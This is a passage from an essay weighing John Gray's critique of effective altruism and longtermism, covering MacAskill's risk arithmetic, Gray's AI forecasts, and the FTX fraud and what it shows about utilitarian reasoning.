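Still, a belief's religious origins don't make it false. In his 2024 essay on magic, Gray quotes Keynes's description of Newton as a man who read the universe as a cryptogram set by the Almighty, but that is no reason to doubt Newton's work on gravity. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to Torres, says that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world and that there is nothing sinister in it. This wouldn't persuade Gray, who attacks that tradition too. But he would need to show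 that the longtermists' estimates are wrong, which he can't do by pointing out that their ideas resemble the rapture.

### Whether longtermists would sacrifice the living

It is Marx, not Gray, who charges that longtermists would sacrifice people alive today for people in the far future. If someone alive in a million years matters as much as someone alive today, and trillions may live then, Marx expects longtermists to leave many of today's 8 billion to suffer while they protect the trillions. Marx also says that MacAskill would put up with "mass death in the near-term" if the long-term prospects stayed open. Gray comes closest to this charge when he says he thinks Singer's followers are bound to see their own lives as means to the greatest good, but he doesn't say that longtermists would sacrifice other people.

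MacAskill denies that present and future people must always count equally. He allows extra concern for people close to us and for contemporaries whose work benefits us. But even if a future person counted for only a hundredth of a living one, the original pandemic programme would still be worth 800,000 lives, against 250,000 for malaria. Hyde takes the same arithmetic further. A 0.0001 per cent chance of a benefit lasting a trillion years has an expected value of a million years, so it would seem to justify almost any sacrifice now.

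Brennan answers that longtermists treat such cases as paradoxes to resolve. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy split their money between present and future causes, partly because the best opportunities in any one field run out. Healthy, educated people in stable countries are also better able to deal with later dangers. But Brennan admits that people who refuse to follow the argument to its extremes struggle to name a principled place to stop. Marx therefore seems wrong about how most longtermists behave, but closer to right about what the calculation alone recommends.

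### The dangers of the next hundred years

Much of what worries longtermists could happen within Gray's own horizon. MacAskill thinks the risk of a war between great powers in the next hundred years is unacceptably high, and people who fear advanced AI generally expect it long before 2100. Some precautions are therefore justified even without counting distant descendants. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, which would be worth $32 million at the malaria charity's cost per life saved.

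Gray has his own reasons to want fewer wars and better defences against disease. He told Cowen that history is full of 50-year periods of improvement that a catastrophic war or a pestilence then swept away. This helps the longtermists' practical case more than their theory. As Plant argues, if we already have reason to care about their priorities, longtermists still have to explain what the million-year view changes.

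MacAskill has since given an answer that takes him further from Gray. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays he released in 2025, he distinguishes surviving (the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century) from flourishing (the expected value of the future if we survive). The abstract of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill 2025) gives illustrative figures of 80 per cent for survival and 10 per cent of the best feasible value for flourishing. Multiplying the two gives an expected future 8 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Certain survival would raise that only to 10 per cent, while doubling the value of the futures in which we survive would raise it to 16 per cent.

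This makes it more important to know what a good future is. James Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, reports the argument that the best future is a very narrow target. Gray would presumably ask who decides what the target is. Writing in April 2026 about the founders of DeepMind, he said that what counts as a problem is a value judgement. One person sees rising divorce rates as family breakdown and another as women's freedom, and no amount of intelligence will settle the matter. Most people would at least recognise extinction and want to avoid it.

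MacAskill's work has meanwhile shifted toward nearer-term questions. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, whose page *William MacAskill* lists articles from March 2026 on the character of AI systems and on practical projects to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He has also argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so, but Gray thinks most plans of that kind will fail because of rivalry.

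### Gray's own forecasts

Gray is wary of speculation, but he makes many predictions himself. In his August 2023 essay *The human era is ending*, he wrote that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs over the coming decade and that there was "no chance of any pause" in its development. He also wrote that warring AI systems might wreck one another and leave human survivors to live among the remains. In 2025, he suggested that if current trends persist, Europe's religious communities may live under their own laws within a generation or so, as religious communities did in the Ottoman Empire. A year later, he warned of mass poverty as professionals lose their work, and of a nuclear war at machine speed that would kill billions but would be more likely to destroy the machines than the human species.

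These forecasts stay within Gray's time horizon, but they are hardly less speculative than MacAskill's, and Gray seldom assigns them probabilities. In the 2026 essay he reports the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within a few decades. Gray evidently thinks extinction is less likely than that, but he doesn't say how much less. His usual method of expecting the future to resemble the past gives him good reason to expect wars, but it is a poor guide to AI if, as he says, AI is a new type of mind beyond human understanding.

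Cowen pressed him on this by asking whether he was betting against the stock market. Gray said he couldn't do it all the time, because the market doesn't go down all the time. This was sensible, but in saying it Gray conceded that one can't predict dates from a general expectation of collapse.

Gray draws practical conclusions from his views, though he isn't asking anyone to move billions of dollars because of an essay. He says Demis Hassabis was right not to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, because global bans are unenforceable and China will press on. That is a confident forecast about many governments, on a matter he considers existential. A reader who thought a pause had a 5 per cent chance of working might still want to try for one, and the only reason Gray gives her to put the chance at zero is his reading of history.

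## What the FTX collapse shows about effective altruism

Gray objects to effective altruism on philosophical grounds, but many people have distrusted the movement since November 2022 because its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to be a fraudster. Dunn argues that the movement's doctrine licensed the fraud. McBain puts more weight on habits and loyalties that made the fraud more likely, while MacAskill has maintained that Bankman-Fried broke the movement's rules. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

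### The rise and fall of FTX

After MacAskill presented him with the case for earning to give in 2012, Bankman-Fried worked at the trading firm Jane Street and then moved into cryptocurrency. He co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research, where nearly everyone was an effective altruist. McBain reports that half the staff quit in 2018, accusing him of being "negligent" and "unethical" and of "misreporting numbers". He then founded FTX, and by 2021 he had an estimated fortune of $22.5 billion, according to the London Review of Books' *Going Infinite*.

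In February 2022 Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. It pledged up to $1 billion in its first year and by June claimed to have spent $132 million. Of that, $36.5 million went to organisations under the umbrella charity Effective Ventures UK. MacAskill chaired the charity's trustees and had co-founded at least four of those organisations. According to Radical Philosophy, the fund also committed $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised. MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk as a possible partner in buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

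FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers found they couldn't withdraw their money. MacAskill and the rest of the Future Fund's team resigned, and police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried a month later. A New York jury convicted him on seven counts on 2 November 2023. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

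The appeals court ruled against Bankman-Fried on 12 June 2026. He had applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he asked the Supreme Court in September to review the conviction and the forfeiture.

### The doubling bet

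People who blame the doctrine often cite an interview that Bankman-Fried gave ten months before the bankruptcy. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian of Jeremy Bentham's kind. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means ranking gambles by expected value alone. Tyler Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

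One round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2 per cent. The gains compound, but so does the risk:

| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 Earths | 1.02 Earths |
| 2 | 26% | 4 Earths | 1.04 Earths |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 Earths | 1.10 Earths |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 Earths | 1.22 Earths |

After ten rounds, expected value is up by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anyone is still alive is only about one in 840. If the number of rounds is unlimited, maximising expected value yields no best plan, because playing once more always has a higher expected value than stopping, yet a player who never stops is certain to destroy everything.

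Bankman-Fried raised two caveats. He wanted to assume the two Earths couldn't affect each other, since people from the first might have colonised the second anyway, and he asked how anyone could know the offer was genuine. But he defended continuing to play the game as stated. Cowen suggested that this would "St. Petersburg paradox" everyone into nonexistence, a reference to a coin-tossing game that has an infinite expected payoff but that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

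At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as a man "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on earth. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, put a court reporter's account of that remark next to the passage from his interview with Bankman-Fried.

### Whether the doctrine licensed the fraud

A person could accept the bet and play all ten rounds in theory without ever touching a customer's deposit. To accept fraud, she would also have to believe that she may break rules against lying and stealing whenever doing so has a higher expected value.

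Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had pleaded guilty, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried had told her attempts to justify such rules within utilitarianism didn't work, and that the only moral rule that mattered was to maximise utility. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors and hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he told Cowen.

Suppose a trader secretly bets $8 billion of customers' deposits at what he thinks is a 90 per cent chance of doubling the money. If he wins, he returns the deposits and gives the other $8 billion to charity. If he loses, the customers lose everything. Even if he counts a dollar lost by a customer as three times as important as a dollar given away, his expected gain is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 × 3 = $4.8 billion in donations. The expected gain is negative only if he counts the customer's dollar as more than nine times as important.

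Most utilitarians would say that this trader has probably overestimated his chances and overlooked that the theft, if it comes to light, will also hurt the charities that depend on him. In February 2023 the managers who had taken over the bankrupt FTX asked recipients of gifts from Bankman-Fried and his companies to return the money or risk legal action to recover it. Utilitarians therefore have good reason to teach a firm rule against fraud. But they justify the rule by its usually better results, so a man who thinks he has found an exception can use the same theory to defend breaking it.

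Dunn makes the broader accusation that effective altruism, like a religious movement, lets its members do what they like now because the future will prove their superior morals right. His best evidence is a message to a Vox reporter in which Bankman-Fried called ethics a "dumb game we woke westerners play". Dunn takes this as contempt for ordinary norms in someone who recognises a higher authority. But McBain thinks the same message suggests that Bankman-Fried used effective altruism to burnish his reputation. If she is right, the doctrine can hardly have been his motive. A few messages sent days after the collapse aren't enough to show who is right.

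There is therefore fairly good evidence that Bankman-Fried's own utilitarianism left room for fraud, but much weaker evidence that effective altruism did. McBain (2023) notes in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's deluded world-view matters* that Bankman-Fried's parents, both law professors at Stanford, raised him as a utilitarian. He held the dangerous part of his philosophy before he met MacAskill, who added a career plan.

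### Whether the movement's habits made it likelier

Some effective altruists praised Sam Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a comparison from the 80,000 Hours podcast's 2022 introduction to him. The presenter said that someone choosing between a certain $1 million for herself and a 10 per cent chance of $15 million should play safe. But a donor choosing between a certain $1 billion for charity and a 10 per cent chance of $15 billion should gamble, because the gamble's expected donation is $1.5 billion, an approach the presenter called "totally rational".

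Choosing a 10% chance of $15 billion over a certain $1 billion is rational only if the fifteenth billion does nearly as much good as the first. If the good done rises with the square root of the money, the gamble's expected good is 0.1 × √15, or about 0.39, times that of the certain billion. A movement that relies on a few donors also has to pay salaries in the years when the gamble fails. But the imagined donor is risking her own money, so the podcast encouraged recklessness, not theft.

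There is better evidence that the movement's habits kept people from finding Bankman-Fried out. One former senior member told McBain that the leaders showed very little curiosity about why so many trusted people had left Alameda. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that members who felt alarmed could conclude they weren't clever or dedicated enough. Members repeated stories about the billionaire who slept on a beanbag and drove a Corolla, though many had visited his $40 million penthouse in the Bahamas. Some former members thought they overlooked the contradiction because he talked like an admirably "hardcore utilitarian".

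Other critics blame the movement's dependence on the rich. Malik (2023), in *ineffective altruism*, argues that it dismisses collective action in favour of individual giving, and so gives the richest people too much power and makes heroes of them. *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, from the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics, similarly argues that the movement's culture "practically invites" capture by wealthy donors. Both describe a real weakness, but universities and museums share it. It also better explains why effective altruists didn't question Bankman-Fried's money than why he stole it.

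Professional investors, who had a strong incentive to check Sam Bankman-Fried's accounts, lost $1.7 billion. Crypto also produced large frauds in which moral philosophy played no part. Alex Mashinsky of Celsius and Do Kwon of Terraform Labs both later pleaded guilty to fraud over businesses that failed in 2022, and neither was known as an effective altruist. The people who walked out of Alameda in 2018 were mostly effective altruists too, so it is hard to blame the fraud on a single habit of mind that they shared with Bankman-Fried, the man they were accusing.

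### MacAskill's replies

In November 2022 MacAskill wrote on Twitter of his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and his "sadness and self-hatred" for falling for the deception. He said that effective altruism emphasises integrity, honesty and "the respect of common-sense moral constraints", so the fraud went against its principles. He also acknowledged that he hadn't heeded warnings that people could misuse his moral ideas.

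His 2019 definition of effective altruism had already mentioned those limits on means, so he didn't invent them after the collapse. But the movement relied on its members to observe them, and had little protection against a major donor who didn't. It is also too simple to blame one rogue actor, since Ellison and two other senior colleagues pleaded guilty to fraud, and she too had moved in effective altruist circles.

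In June 2023 MacAskill said that "even in hindsight" he had no reason to suspect Bankman-Fried of fraud. McBain accepts that nobody has suggested senior effective altruists knew of it. But her sources confirmed earlier reports that MacAskill and others had been warned repeatedly about Bankman-Fried's business practices. A warning that Bankman-Fried misreported numbers wasn't proof of fraud, but it was a good reason for MacAskill not to vouch for him to Elon Musk.

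MacAskill came closer to admitting this when he wrote that he would be less quick to infer integrity from signs of strong moral motivation, such as being vegan or planning to give away a fortune. He also wrote a document arguing that he should not be the face of effective altruism, and he stopped chairing the trustees of Effective Ventures UK that September. In April 2024 he discussed the collapse at length with Sam Harris on the Making Sense podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (2024). Their discussion included the logic of earning to give and the problems of focusing on long-term outcomes.

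### Gray's arguments applied to FTX

Gray has made no known statement about FTX, so this paragraph applies his 2015 arguments to it and does not report his own verdict. In The New York Review of Books, he defended an ordinary ethics that includes duties to particular people and absolute prohibitions. That ethics leaves little room for taking customers' money for a good cause. An exchange owes its customers the money they deposit. On Gray's view, an employee who refused to move that money to Alameda would not be reasoning wrongly, even if she was sure that moving it would save more lives. She would be like the person who won't serve as a camp guard, though much less would be at stake.

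The appeals court reached a similar conclusion in law. Bankman-Fried argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that people would get their money back. Some of the investments did well. A stake in the AI company Anthropic substantially helped to repay customers, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. The judges held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). A court can apply that rule without taking a side in moral philosophy, but it is the kind of rule Gray says people are right to keep.

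Gray's essay doesn't show that he foresaw the scandal. It describes people who give away kidneys and agonise over ice cream, and he worries about what their theory does to their own lives. He mentions high-earning careers in passing, but not the temptations they bring. Amia Srinivasan, an Oxford philosopher whom both McBain and Malik quote, came closer to foreseeing it when she wrote in the same year that effective altruism tries to understand power only in order to align itself with it.

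People can also condemn the fraud without accepting Gray's philosophy, since MacAskill's common-sense constraints forbid it. Gray's argument is relevant to how secure those constraints are. If they are only useful rules for producing good results, a confident person can argue his way around them, as Bankman-Fried seems to have done. But an effective altruist can agree with Gray about fraud and still ask which malaria charity is best if the constraints have moral authority apart from their results, as MacAskill's definition allows.

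### The forecast about Comte's church

Gray predicted that Singer's movement would fade away like Comte's church, but he did not say when, so the prediction is hard to test. Comte's ideas also faded slowly. Gray notes that they influenced George Eliot and Herbert Spencer. Brazil put a version of Comte's motto on its flag in 1889, 32 years after his death. Effective altruism is only about 17 years old.

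Effective altruism has not disappeared so far. In 2023 a former member complained to McBain that everybody was "fleeing the community", but Julia Wise, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said most people were putting their outrage aside and getting on with the work. Giving What We Can, which began with 23 members, had around 10,000 pledgers by 2025. That is respectable growth, but it falls far short of Singer's hope that the ideal of doing the most good would become mainstream.

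The movement lost Bankman-Fried's money but kept its largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said it wanted to work with more funders. The label "effective altruism" may have fared worse than the movement's institutions. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had already written that effective altruism "isn't a great brand for wide public outreach".

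The movement's ties to AI companies are the strongest evidence against Gray's forecast. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. Few philosophical movements have had such influence on a major industry so soon, but many effective altruists are not proud of it, because they fear what the industry is building. When someone on the movement's forum asked what it had achieved, one member replied, with a crying emoji, that it had helped to found all three leading AI companies.
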